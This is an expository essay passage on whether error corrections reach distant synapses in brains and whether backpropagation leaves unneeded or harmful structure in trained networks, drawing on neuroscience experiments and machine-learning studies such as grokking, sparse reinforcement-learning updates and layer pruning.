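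Laborieux and Zenke tested this on handwritten digits. With a nudge of 0.1, the network's error rate was 1.9% without noise. When they added a little noise to every neuron, it rose to 88.7%, hardly better than guessing. With a nudge of 0.4 and the same noise, the error rate was 3.0%. In deep networks, small nudges also produced too little signal in the layers far from the output, even without added noise.

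Their solution is a strong nudge that rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Each synapse responds only to the part of its neurons' joint activity that follows the same rhythm. The distortions caused by a strong nudge mostly appear at other frequencies, so the synapse can filter them out. With noise, the error rate was 2.0%. A version in which the rhythm never stopped did equally well and needed no separate phases.

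The researchers suggest that the nudge's oscillation may be linked to rhythms in the brain. However, the network must settle much faster than the nudge oscillates, and their estimate took about ten cycles to become accurate. If the nudge followed the brain's theta rhythm, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, ten cycles would require 1.25 to 2.5 seconds of steady input. The researchers also represent the neurons' activity with complex numbers, which they interpret as the strength and timing of an oscillation.

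A learning rule can be noisy and still be right on average. In *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles*, Litman (2025) proved that in a network with heat-like random fluctuations, the average local update follows the exact gradient of a well-defined objective for a nudge of any size. With a strong nudge, that objective is not quite the original loss. But a brain would still have to average over enough fluctuations, and it would have few chances to do so for an error that rarely occurs.

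Noise hides the signal more in layers far from the output if the signal shrinks along the way. If each layer halves the signal and the noise stays the same, the shift is about a thousand times smaller ten layers behind the first hidden neuron. With a nudge of 0.1, it would take about 60,000 independent samples to average the noise down to the size of the signal. Backpropagation would also compute a tiny gradient there, but a computer has almost no noise to hide it. In a brain, shortcut connections or weights that preserve the signal would reduce the problem.

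This gives orthonormal's second premise some support that doesn't depend on locality. As with a broadcast reward, noise could hide the correction for a rare error, but here it would affect distant connections most. The same noise would change those connections at random, though, and over decades it could wear away an elaborate pattern as easily as preserve it. A lasting pattern would need something else to maintain it, such as frequent experiences in which it is useful.

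## How far corrections reach in the brain

In predictive coding and equilibrium propagation, a local rule can correct a distant connection after a single error if activity has time to spread and noise doesn't hide the signal. Only experiments can show whether neurons in a brain receive such corrections.

The best evidence would be finding that a neuron far from the outcome receives a signal specific to its own contribution. If two neurons affect the outcome in opposite ways, the same error should send them opposite signals, which a broadcast such as dopamine can't do. Blocking those signals should also impair learning.

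### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite effects

Researchers usually can't run this test because they don't know how a particular neuron contributes to behaviour. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by assigning the contributions themselves. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

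Researchers linked a few neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area toward the back of the brain, to a striped pattern on a screen. They randomly assigned the neurons to two groups. Activity in the first group, which had four or five neurons, turned the pattern toward a target angle, and activity in the second group turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got sugar water. Six mice improved over 14 days of training, mainly by quieting the second group.

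Each of these neurons has a long dendrite, a branch that receives input, extending toward the surface of the cortex. Feedback from other areas arrives mostly at the dendrite's far end, while input from the senses arrives nearer the cell body. The researchers used a fluorescent indicator to measure activity in both places, then calculated how much stronger or weaker the far signal was than expected from the near one.

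When the error was shrinking, the far signals were relatively strong in the first group and relatively weak in the second. When the error was growing, the pattern reversed. This happened in all six mice and remained when the team compared only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both conditions. A single broadcast signal can't explain these opposite changes in the two groups.

In a second set of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory neurons that act on the far dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice learned less well. This result is less conclusive because the inhibition also made the recorded neurons less active overall, which might impair learning by itself. The signals were also faint. Software using signals from the far dendrites of all the recorded neurons could correctly predict whether a trial was about to succeed only 57% of the time,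 compared with 50% for guessing.

The experiment provides less evidence about how far corrections reach. The chosen neurons controlled the pattern directly, so they were the output layer of this task. In the chain of three weights, they correspond to the neuron after w3, not the one after w1. Information about the error had to cross several synapses between the eyes and these neurons, but the team didn't test whether the neurons that feed into them also get corrections. Some neurons with no link to the screen showed the same opposite signals if their activity tended to rise and fall with one of the groups, but they may have just shared that group's inputs. Francioni and colleagues leave open whether each level of the cortex works out its own errors or receives them from another level, as in backpropagation.

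Mice can learn a similar task quickly. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), ten mice used a single neuron in the motor cortex to control how fast a reward port moved. They improved markedly within 40 trials, or about seven minutes. By the earlier estimate for broadcast rewards, picking out one neuron's effect among 10,000 others would take about 10,000 trials. A neuron-specific signal could explain the difference. But a mouse can already produce many patterns of activity, for instance by preparing different movements, and it may only need to find one that happens to excite the right neuron, which would require no precise correction of upstream synapses.

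### Plasticity after a single experience

To correct a rare error, the brain also has to learn from very few occurrences. As *Rapid memory encoding in a recurrent network model* (2023) points out, Hebbian learning relies on repeated pairings of activity, whereas people and animals remember events that happened once, so it has trouble with rare errors.

Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity can change a neuron's synapses after a single event. Researchers have studied it mostly in the hippocampus, a region essential for remembering events and places, where many neurons fire only when the animal is in a certain location, called the neuron's place field. In the standard experiment, a mouse runs on a treadmill while researchers inject current into one hippocampal neuron, which causes a long surge of voltage called a plateau potential. According to *A generalized mathematical framework for the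 calcium control hypothesis* (2025), after a single plateau the neuron fires at a location the mouse passed a few seconds before or after the plateau. A mouse running at 20 centimetres per second covers 60 centimetres of track in three seconds. The synapses must therefore keep some record of their activity for seconds, much longer than Hebb's rule allows.

The same process happens without injected current. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022) found that previously silent neurons gained place fields abruptly, in a single lap, after an average of about 23 laps. The process can also create responses to things other than places. In *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations consistent with behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* (2026), mice learned an odor-based memory task. When the researchers used light to trigger plateau-like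 events in single neurons, those neurons developed new responses to odors.

Existing memories can change too. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021) studied neurons that already had a place field. A second plateau close to the old field moves it there, while one further away adds a second field and leaves the first intact.

A single event can rewire a neuron, but the change is a correction only if it depends on whether things went well or badly. Plateaus depend on input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area, and *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* (2025) treats the timing of that input as roughly random. A random plateau would store whatever was happening at the time, good or bad. The 2022 study gives the entorhinal cortex a more active role in directing what the hippocampus learns, so the input may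 carry some information about which experiences matter. These experiments weaken the idea that rare events leave no trace, but they don't show that a neuron receives information about its own share in an error, and they provide little evidence about whether an error can change a distant habit.

### Errors as changes in activity

Some theorists think the cortex approximates backpropagation without sending errors as separate signals. In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues argued that feedback connections could shift the activity of neurons in earlier layers, and that the size of the shift could serve as the error for adjusting synapses. Equilibrium propagation also uses shifts in activity as errors.

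In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) proposes that the brain learns by comparing a prediction with the outcome about five times a second. Cortical areas send a prediction of what will happen next to the pulvinar, part of a relay station deep in the brain called the thalamus. About 100 milliseconds later, strong bursts from lower cortical areas replace the prediction with what happened. The change spreads through the cortex along two-way connections, and each synapse strengthens or weakens according to how activity differs between the prediction and the outcome.

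As evidence, O'Reilly cites a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues on connected pairs of neurons in a laboratory preparation. They made both neurons in a pair fire at one rate for 100 milliseconds and then at the same or a different rate for another 100, and repeated the pattern ten times.

| First 100 ms | Second 100 ms | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 spikes per second | 50 spikes per second | Stronger |
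| 50 | 25 | Weaker |
| 25 | 25 | No net change |
| 50 | 50 | No net change |

The synapses responded to the change in activity. Hebb's rule instead predicts the most strengthening in the last row, where the neurons fire together most.

This experiment tests what a synapse does with a rise or fall in activity. It can't show that in a living brain the rise or fall contains the right correction for an error elsewhere. Corrections also have limited time to travel. In Goemaere and colleagues' simplified model of settling, a signal sent back ten layers has about an eighth of its original strength after 100 milliseconds if each neuron takes 10 milliseconds to respond, and about 2% if each takes 20. Two-way connections could carry errors some distance within one cycle, but small errors might fade before reaching the deepest patterns.

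O'Reilly calls the conclusion that no other current theory suffices "deliberately provocative". Much of the case for it rests on the success of backpropagation in artificial networks. That success is a reason to expect something similar in the brain, but not direct evidence of it.

*Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) looked for backpropagation in human brain activity by comparing the gradients of DINOv3, a vision model, with brain scans of people looking at the same pictures. The gradients predicted activity in the visual cortex, but the order of the brain responses in space and time didn't fit backpropagation, which works down from the top of the hierarchy. This is evidence against a textbook backward pass in human vision. It is weaker evidence against the other proposals, because brain scans could easily miss faint signals in dendrites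 and the brain may be learning toward a different goal from the model's.

### Circuits that build their own feedback

All these theories need suitable feedback connections. No engineer wires a brain, so "the brain has to organize itself," as Liao told Michalowski (2026) in *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*.

*How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024; final version in PNAS, October 2026) showed how feedback could organize itself from random connections. In their network, one stream of neurons carries activity forward and another carries errors back. Cross-connections between the streams deliver teaching signals without making neurons fire. Every connection starts out random and changes by the product of two nearby signals minus a small decay.

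Paired cross-connections become equal because both receive the same push and lose the same fraction of their strength. Suppose one starts at 0.8 and the other at −0.4, the push adds 0.1 to each, and decay removes 10%. After one step they are 0.82 and −0.26, and the difference between them has fallen from 1.2 to 1.08. The difference shrinks by 10% at every step, regardless of the push, because the push changes both connections equally.

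Useful feedback also requires the route back through each layer to match the route forward. The researchers observed this match in most layers when training went well, but they have not proved that it will occur. If both kinds of matching hold, each update equals the gradient multiplied by a matrix that can change the gradient's size and direction but never make the update point against the gradient.

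On CIFAR-10, the network scored 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for backpropagation and 47.9% for feedback alignment. It also narrowly beat backpropagation on five of the six other image sets. The scores were low because these were small, simple networks. In one example with four hidden layers, the mismatch between the forward and backward routes rose sharply in an early layer and training failed.

In *The Self-Assembling Brain*, a commentary on the paper, Huh (2026) explains that depth is a problem because small errors in the feedback compound from layer to layer. If each layer preserved 90% of the correct signal, only 35% would remain after ten layers. Huh also notes that nobody has yet identified cortical connections that deliver teaching signals without helping to make neurons fire. The network also needs its input to stay constant while it learns, as equilibrium propagation does.

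*Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines* (Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio, 2025) makes a related but stronger claim, that almost any circuit can follow a version of the gradient if its synapses combine two different signals and become stable. Part of the circuit could in principle follow the gradient uphill and make results worse, but in simulations of 100 randomly wired networks, all the layers came to follow it in the same direction during training. The researchers can prove this only for certain kinds of circuit, and don't yet fully understand why it happens in others. If the theory is right, anatomy reveals little about the brain's learning rule, and the absence of textbook feedback wiring is weak evidence against gradient-like learning.

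### Why many learning rules look Hebbian

Measurements of synapses have the same problem. Neuroscientists often observe Hebbian changes, but Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025) showed in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners* that gradient descent with weight decay can produce changes that look Hebbian too.

Suppose training has almost finished and a weight is steady at 2. Weight decay removes 1% of it at each step, or 0.02, so the learning signal must add 0.02 on average to keep it there. An incoming activity of 1 makes the receiving neuron's activity 2, so Hebb's rule would also increase the weight. If the weight were −2, the learning signal and Hebb's rule would both push it down. Whatever its purpose, any learning rule that holds weights steady against decay must therefore agree with Hebb's rule on average.

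In a small transformer trained with a common optimizer, the similarity between gradient updates and Hebbian updates was about zero without weight decay and 0.99 with it. A similarity of 1 means the updates point in the same direction. In one experiment, even updates from a random network that couldn't learn the task reached a similarity of 0.50.

The mathematics is sound, but it guarantees only some agreement, and only near the end of learning. In larger networks, some layers showed the opposite pattern. A brain that keeps learning may never be steady enough for the result to apply. The result also isn't evidence for gradient descent, since networks trained with Hebbian rules didn't end up following the gradient. But it does mean that researchers can't tell from Hebbian-looking changes alone which rule produced them. Because the researchers set the activity themselves, controlled experiments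 like Jang's can exclude some rules, but these experiments can't show where a neuron's signals come from in a living brain.

### Learning from little data

One objection to orthonormal's argument was that people seem to learn from less data than AI models. Memory may explain how. O'Reilly describes a long-standing theory that the hippocampus quickly stores individual events while the neocortex slowly learns general patterns. During rest and sleep, hippocampal neurons often repeat sequences of activity from earlier experience, which neuroscientists call replay. Replay could let a person learn from one event even if each synapse in the cortex needed many repetitions.

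Replay would speed up corrections in the row of neurons where a correction moves inward one neuron each time the error occurs. If the brain replayed a single event 60 times, and each replay counted as an occurrence, even the twentieth neuron would make more than 99% of the change without the error happening again.

Replay therefore answers the objection about data, and it could also let corrections reach upstream synapses, but only if it brought back both the faulty pattern and the bad result. If the brain replayed the frowns after a bad joke without the assumption that made the joke seem harmless, little would drive the synapses behind that assumption to change. Girardeau and colleagues found in 2009 that rats learned a maze more slowly when the researchers disrupted the brain waves that usually accompany replay in sleep. That is good evidence that replay helps memory, but not that it corrects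 old beliefs. Replay also can't help with an error that the brain never stored, so it supports orthonormal's exception for memorable events more than it helps with dull ones.

Attention might help direct corrections to the right synapses. In a model that Roelfsema and van Ooyen published in 2005, the neurons behind a chosen action send feedback to the earlier neurons that contributed to the choice. A broadcast reward then changes mainly those neurons' synapses. In the chain, the feedback at the first hidden neuron would be w3 × w2, which is 0.5, or −0.5 if w3 flipped to −1. Combined with a broadcast error, this feedback would give w1 a correction with the right sign. In simulations, the model learned to classify inputs about as efficiently as a network trained on correct answers. But the model is a proposal about what attention could do, and it needs feedback weights that match the forward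 ones.

### Protecting old learning

The other objection was that updating everything damages what a network already knows. Suppose a child's expectation that a dog will be friendly is the sum of two weights, one for "dog" that starts at 1 and one for "belongs to the neighbour" that starts at 0. The neighbour's dog bites the child, so the expectation for that dog should fall to 0. A gradient step can lower both weights by 0.5, which also halves the expectation for other people's dogs, whereas the child can leave that expectation unchanged by lowering only the second weight to -1.

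| | Expectation for other dogs | Expectation for the neighbour's dog |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bite | 1 | 1 |
| After changing both weights | 0.5 | 0 |
| After changing only the "neighbour" weight | 1 | 0 |

If other dogs are friendly, the restricted update is better because changing both weights causes interference. But if the child has moved to a place where most dogs bite, the restricted update preserves a bad general belief, so the child makes the full mistake again with the next dog and learns another exception. A brain that protects old learning could therefore keep harmful slack even when the error reaches the faulty belief.

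Evidence from mice suggests that restricting changes protects earlier learning. In 2015, Cichon and Gan reported that learning different movements triggered electrical surges on different dendritic branches of the same neurons, strengthening synapses there. When they silenced a type of inhibitory neuron, different tasks often triggered surges on the same branches. Learning a second task then weakened synapses that the first had strengthened, and the mice got worse at the first task. The study tested only recently learned skills, not habits of many years.

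In *Transitioning from global to local computational strategies during brain-machine interface learning* (Bridges, Stickle and Moxon, 2024), animals learned to control a moving platform with their brain activity. At first, neurons in both halves of the brain changed their firing. As the animals improved, only the neurons that controlled the platform changed theirs. The changes may have narrowed because the animals had found what worked, so this is weaker evidence that the brain was protecting anything.

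Artificial networks can also protect what they learned earlier. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and makes the important ones harder to change. It works with backpropagation and lets networks learn several tasks in turn while forgetting much less. Prospective configuration may reduce interference without blocking updates. So if brains keep more old patterns than AI models, the reason may be how strongly each protects earlier learning rather than how far error signals travel.

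### What experiments have yet to test

Orthonormal's first premise may be literally true, but the second, that rare errors never reach patterns far upstream, is still a conjecture. Some cortical neurons receive their own error signals, but no one knows how far upstream such signals continue.

Researchers could use the brain-computer interface to test how far corrections reach. They could identify neurons that feed into the ones controlling the screen, then neurons that feed into those, and check whether each receives a signal that matches its effect on the task. They could also make some errors rare to separate the effect of distance from that of frequency. If the signals faded after one or two synapses even for frequent errors, the second premise would have its first direct support. If they stayed accurate over many synapses, anyone defending the argument would need another reason why old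 patterns survive, such as noise, rarity or the protection of earlier learning.

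## What backpropagation leaves unoptimized

According to orthonormal, backpropagation removes the patterns a brain would keep, because it adjusts everything that contributed to an error. But adjusting a pattern doesn't always remove it, and some structure doesn't affect the loss, so backpropagation doesn't adjust it and Millidge's no-slack argument for Conjecture doesn't cover it. The claim about AI models is easier to check than the one about brains, because researchers can open a trained network and switch parts of it off. Nobody has yet tested directly whether brains keep patterns that errors don't correct.

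### Structure that the loss ignores

Suppose an input of 1 reaches the output through two parallel weights, so that the output is their sum. The target is 2 and the weights start at 5 and −4. Both have a gradient of −1, so a step of size 0.5 takes them to 5.5 and −3.5. The output is now correct and learning stops, although the two weights still mostly cancel each other out. More training of this kind would keep the difference between them at 9, because it changes both weights by the same amount at every step.

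Backpropagation also provides no gradient to a neuron that never fires during training. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their summed input is negative. If such a neuron computes the input minus 5, and every training input lies between 0 and 1, it outputs zero throughout training. Its outgoing weight has a gradient of zero because its activity is zero, and its incoming weight has a gradient of zero because small changes to that weight leave the neuron's output at zero. Unlike a neuron with no outgoing connection, which can't affect the network's output for any input, this neuron has no effect only while inputs stay in that range. If an input of 7 arrives after training, the neuron outputs 2, and with an outgoing weight of 3 it adds 6 to the network's output.

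The loss also does not penalize extra computation. A network of fixed size usually performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are, so doubling a number in one layer and halving it in the next takes no more computation than passing it through both layers unchanged. Spikes use energy in a brain, which is if anything a reason to expect less useless activity in brains than in AI models.

Weight decay does change structure that doesn't affect the loss. With a decay of 1% per step, the difference between the two weights in the first example falls from 9 to about 0.06 in 500 steps. The error keeps their sum close to 2, so both end up near 1. Decay also gradually shrinks the weights of silent and unconnected neurons.

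Weight decay penalizes large weights, but unneeded structure can have small ones. If one layer doubles its input and the next halves it, decay pulls the weights from 2 and 0.5 toward 1 and 1, which leaves two steps where one would do. Decay also leaves duplicate neurons in place. Suppose one neuron does a job with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. The squares of its weights, which decay in effect penalizes, add up to 2. Two identical neurons can do the same job if all four of their weights are about 0.71, because each contributes half of the output. Their squares also add up to 2, so the penalty is the same for one neuron as for two.

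### A harmful pattern that training strengthens

Neutral slack is consistent with orthonormal's argument, which is about patterns that help cause errors. Harmful slack can survive backpropagation only if something outweighs or weakens the push against it.

A harmful pattern may persist because it helps elsewhere, as with the habit that helps in 99 cases out of 100. The benefit can be tiny if the harm is rare enough. Suppose a pattern raises the loss by 1 unit on one example in a million and lowers it by 0.00001 units on every example. Over a million examples, it lowers the total loss by 10 units and raises it by 1, so training strengthens it.

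The best solution is to keep the pattern and switch it off in the bad case. This would save one more unit per million examples, so the gradient pushes towards it if the network can build the switch gradually. If some neuron already fires only in the bad case, a single growing weight from it could suppress the pattern. Building the switch is much harder if the bad case combines two common features, such as a Friday and a large contract, and the pattern is useful when either occurs alone. Connecting the switch to just one of them would make results worse. The network needs a neuron that detects the combination, but for this task neither that neuron nor the switch is useful without the other.

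The forum post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* makes this point about gradient descent in general. It compares two equally deep craters in the loss landscape, one isolated and one with a valley leading down into it. Training is far more likely to end up in the second, because each step along the valley already lowers the loss.

Even when the gradient can reach the switch, rare bad cases barely change its weight. Suppose one example in a million is a bad case, training averages gradients over batches of 1,000 examples, the step size is 0.1, and the switch needs a weight of 1. Each bad case contributes a gradient of 1, which averaging cuts to 0.001, so the weight moves by 0.0001. Reaching 1 therefore takes 10,000 bad cases, or ten billion examples. If weight decay also removes 0.01% of the weight at each step, the weight loses about a tenth of its value between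 one bad case and the next. It levels off at about 0.001, so the network never builds a working switch.

Common optimizers such as AdamW take larger steps for weights whose past gradients were small, which would help a weight that only the rare case uses. More training data also helps. A one-in-a-million case appears ten million times in ten trillion words, so a frontier model trained on that much text has a good chance of learning this exception. An error that occurs once in a trillion words would still appear only about ten times.

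### Pushes that arrive too weak

A gradient shrinks about a millionfold when it passes back through twenty weights of 0.5 in a row. With a step size of 0.1 and an error of 1 at the output, a harmful weight behind them would need roughly ten million steps to change by 1. Modern networks largely avoid this by adding shortcuts around their layers. The gradient also shrinks as the answers improve. With the usual loss for choosing among several answers, a network that gives the right one a probability of 99.9% gets an error signal of only 0.001 at that answer's output. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct a bad pattern that the rest of the network has learned to cancel out.

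The silent neuron becomes harmful slack if the task needs it. Suppose a network consists of one such neuron, its inputs are positive, and its output should equal its input. If its weight starts at 0.1, training raises it to 1. If it starts at −1, the output and gradient are always 0, so training never corrects the error. Large networks have many neurons, so one bad start matters less, and separate training runs usually reach similar losses. According to the forum post, these losses are similar because they average over the many structures a network might or might not learn, and not every run finds the best possible weights. The post also notes that developers stop training language models before the loss has settled.

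Rounding can keep a small update from changing a stored weight. Computers often store weights in bfloat16, a compact number format in which the next value after 1 is about 1.008, so a weight raised from 1 to 1.003 rounds back to 1. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) measured this effect in five language models during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. An update has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its rounded value. At the paper's learning rate, a weight of 1 would need about 1,300 typical steps in the same direction to change that much.

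Most training systems also keep a more precise copy of the weights, in which small updates add up until they are large enough to change the rounded weights. With this copy, rounding only delays a correction that would otherwise never happen.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks that each draw a single picture provide vivid evidence of unneeded structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two that draw the same skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour, so researchers can also display any hidden neuron's activity as a picture. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers gave the second network the same layout with random weights, then trained it by gradient descent until its skull looked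 identical.

In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and later layers reuse it. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or close an eye. In the trained network, 12 layers of disorderly patches become symmetrical only at the output, and changing any one weight distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. The disorder remained when the researchers looked at combinations of neurons, so it was not just an artifact of looking at neurons one at a time.

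Both networks draw the skull correctly, so the loss does not penalize the messier one. The mess may also have little to do with backpropagation. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which evolution toward a fixed Picbreeder image produced more bloated networks than the original breeding had. They suspect that aiming at one fixed target matters more than how the weights are changed.

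Their evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. A fractured ability to add would explain this. It would be harmful slack, because the method the model used for pencils could have prevented the mistakes. GPT-4 got such sums right, but the researchers don't know whether it had learned one general method or just covered more cases separately.

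Fractured structure can also become harmful if training continues. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this with a V-shaped function that turns both −3 and 3 into 3. They built some networks by hand so that both halves of the V depended on the same weights, and trained others from scratch. They then retrained all of them on positive inputs only, making the V flatter and then steep again 20 times. The networks trained from scratch forgot much more of the negative half. The hand-built networks had this advantage only when the slope changed in small steps, and they lost it when the new target was a sawtooth that didn't fit their structure.

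The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones when the retraining suited them. Lehman and Stanley then added spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks, with outgoing weights so close to zero that the pictures stayed the same. After ten rounds of retraining, the networks with more spare neurons had forgotten more in every task, because retraining had used those neurons in ways that disrupted the rest of the picture. So structure that is neutral at the end of one stage of training can do damage in the next, and today's language models are trained in several stages. These networks are tiny, though, and most of the retraining targets came from the Picbreeder networks themselves.

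Two other follow-ups suggest that gradient descent can produce more orderly structure under the right conditions:

- Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress the activity of the first. The first network's loss then includes a penalty for activity that is hard to compress. When it learned to draw a butterfly, its hidden neurons followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.
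- Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled another in the same layer, and retrained what was left. One network went from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons became visibly more symmetrical. Three standard ways of removing weights had no such effect at the same size. The method also worked best at a particular depth, which differed from picture to picture.

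The second result illustrates how much duplication ordinary training leaves in a network. The network could do its job with about 6% of its weights, but the original loss didn't reward it for doing so.

### Reinforcement learning changes few weights

Language models first learn to predict text and then usually go through further training, often including reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of ten models before and after reinforcement learning. It left between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights effectively unchanged, while training on example answers left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

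In one model that the team examined more closely, 72% of the weights never changed, 20% did, and the other 8% received updates that cancelled out over time. Millidge had named cancellation as the exception that would be hardest to detect, but here the researchers could count those weights. When they repeated the training with only the 20% free to change, the model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% after normal training.

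Later work has changed the interpretation of these figures. The 2025 study counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a fixed amount. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a measure suited to bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged. When they raised the learning rate, most of these weights did change, so many had been receiving updates too small to alter their stored values. Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements agree. Orthonormal's third premise, that backpropagation pushes everything upstream of an error, is therefore close to true of the gradients in this stage, but most of the pushes have no immediate effect.

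Other results suggest that most of these small pushes aren't needed. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues replaced AdamW with the plain gradient step in *Do We Need Adam?* (2026). Fewer than 0.5% of the weights changed, yet an eight-billion-weight model averaged 55.8% on six tests, compared to 55.6% with AdamW.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*. They measured how much each weight affects the probabilities of the model's own answers, and proved that a weight with little effect on them can get only a small average gradient, unless the training signal is very large. For example, after the words "She drank a cup of", a weight that makes "tea" and "coffee" more likely by the same amount hardly affects the choice between them. When they trained only the 0.1% of weights with the largest effects, a small model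 improved 85% as much as it did with full training. When they trained 5% of the weights, it improved almost 99% as much.

An unchanged weight may already have a good value, so it isn't necessarily unoptimized. These studies show that reinforcement learning leaves most of the earlier structure in place, which may include abilities that the model no longer displays. They don't show that this structure does harm, and the mathematics result is evidence against harm, since freezing most of the weights did not lower the score. The pattern may also depend on how long training lasts. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights gradually falls as reinforcement learning continues.

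Reinforcement learning can also leave bad habits uncorrected for a reason unrelated to small gradients. The model generates its own training examples, so if a habit never appears in them, there is no error to trace back to it.

### Grokking, where unneeded circuits disappear

Continued training sometimes removes patterns that earlier training left behind. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 to 96. In fewer than 1,000 steps, the model got at least 99% of the training problems right. Its accuracy on problems it had not seen stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps, then rose to 99% by about step 79,000. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

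Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a similar network in 2023 and found that the change was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorized the answers. It then gradually built a general method for computing them while the memorized answers were still in place. In the last phase, which they called cleanup, weight decay removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new problems rose sharply.

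Weight decay can determine which of two methods a network keeps when both give the same loss. Suppose memorizing takes 100 weights of size 1, while the general method takes 10 weights of size 2 and gives equally confident answers. The decay penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 100 for memorizing and 40 for the general method, so the network can reduce the penalty by relying on the general method and shrinking the weights used for memorizing.

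Memorized answers are almost neutral for the training loss because they are correct on every training problem, but they reduce accuracy on new problems by interfering with the general method. Backpropagation can remove such harmful structure, but training errors alone provide little pressure to do so.

Sheppard and colleagues cite several cases of grokking without weight decay, although the forum post says that grokking happens "basically only" when training penalizes large weights, as weight decay does. Their own penalty on activity that is hard to compress made grokking about 12 times faster when they combined it with weight decay.

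The cleanup in this example took about 80 times as long as learning the training problems. A language model doesn't get that much extra training on most of what it learns, so it could easily keep memorized answers alongside a general method.

### Leftovers of training

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, argued in the 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism* that researchers should not try to explain a model from its final state alone. Some of its features may have been useful earlier in training and then remained, like vestigial organs.

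Gradient descent can easily produce such leftovers. Suppose a network can get the right answer by a crude method that it learns quickly or a better one that takes longer to learn. The network comes to rely on the crude method first. By the time the better method works, the crude one is already right in almost every case, so there is hardly any error left to make the network switch. The leftover is neutral if the two methods always agree, but if the crude one fails on one example in a hundred, those failures push the network toward the better method and the leftover should shrink.

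The skull networks fit this account. In Picbreeder, symmetry appeared long before the skull did, so the skull inherited it. The other network was trained to produce the skull from the start, and it learned the two sides separately. Kumar and colleagues speculate that, similarly, a language model trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time may develop a makeshift arithmetic just for calculus, because its general arithmetic hasn't developed yet.

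A harmful pattern can also be temporary. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied language models at a point in training when they chose the wrong one of two names more often than chance. Part of the cause was a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words. These heads copied a name that the text had repeated. When the researchers replaced the heads' response to each text with an average response, the preference for the correct name improved in all four models they tested. The same heads were not harmful throughout training, so someone who examined only that stage could have mistaken a temporary problem for one that training leaves in place.

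### Removing parts of a trained model

If removing a part doesn't change results on a task, the part probably neither helped nor hurt performance on it, but if results improve, the part was harmful for that task.

Many parts of a language model seem close to neutral. According to earlier studies reviewed in *DDCL-INCRT* (2026), researchers can remove most attention heads with little effect on a given task, and up to half of the attention layers without a significant loss of performance. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the layers in the second half of a model don't build further on the results of earlier ones, and that harder inputs don't get deeper processing. Deeper models mostly spread the same kind of computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of depth in models with 1.5 billion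 to 32 billion weights. The unused depth might be harmful slack if it could have helped with hard problems, but neither study shows that training could have made better use of it.

However, calling these layers "redundant" can be misleading. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested nine layers that had looked redundant in one model. Reducing their contribution by 10% raised perplexity from 22.6 to 27.0, and removing it completely raised perplexity to 15.5 million, so the model could no longer predict text. Each layer made only a small correction, but later layers depended on those corrections.

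The measure researchers use also affects which layers look unnecessary. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), researchers used two measures to select eight layers each for removal from the same model, and the two sets had no layer in common. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which the pattern of redundancy changed with the goal used to measure it. A layer may therefore be unnecessary for one task but necessary for another.

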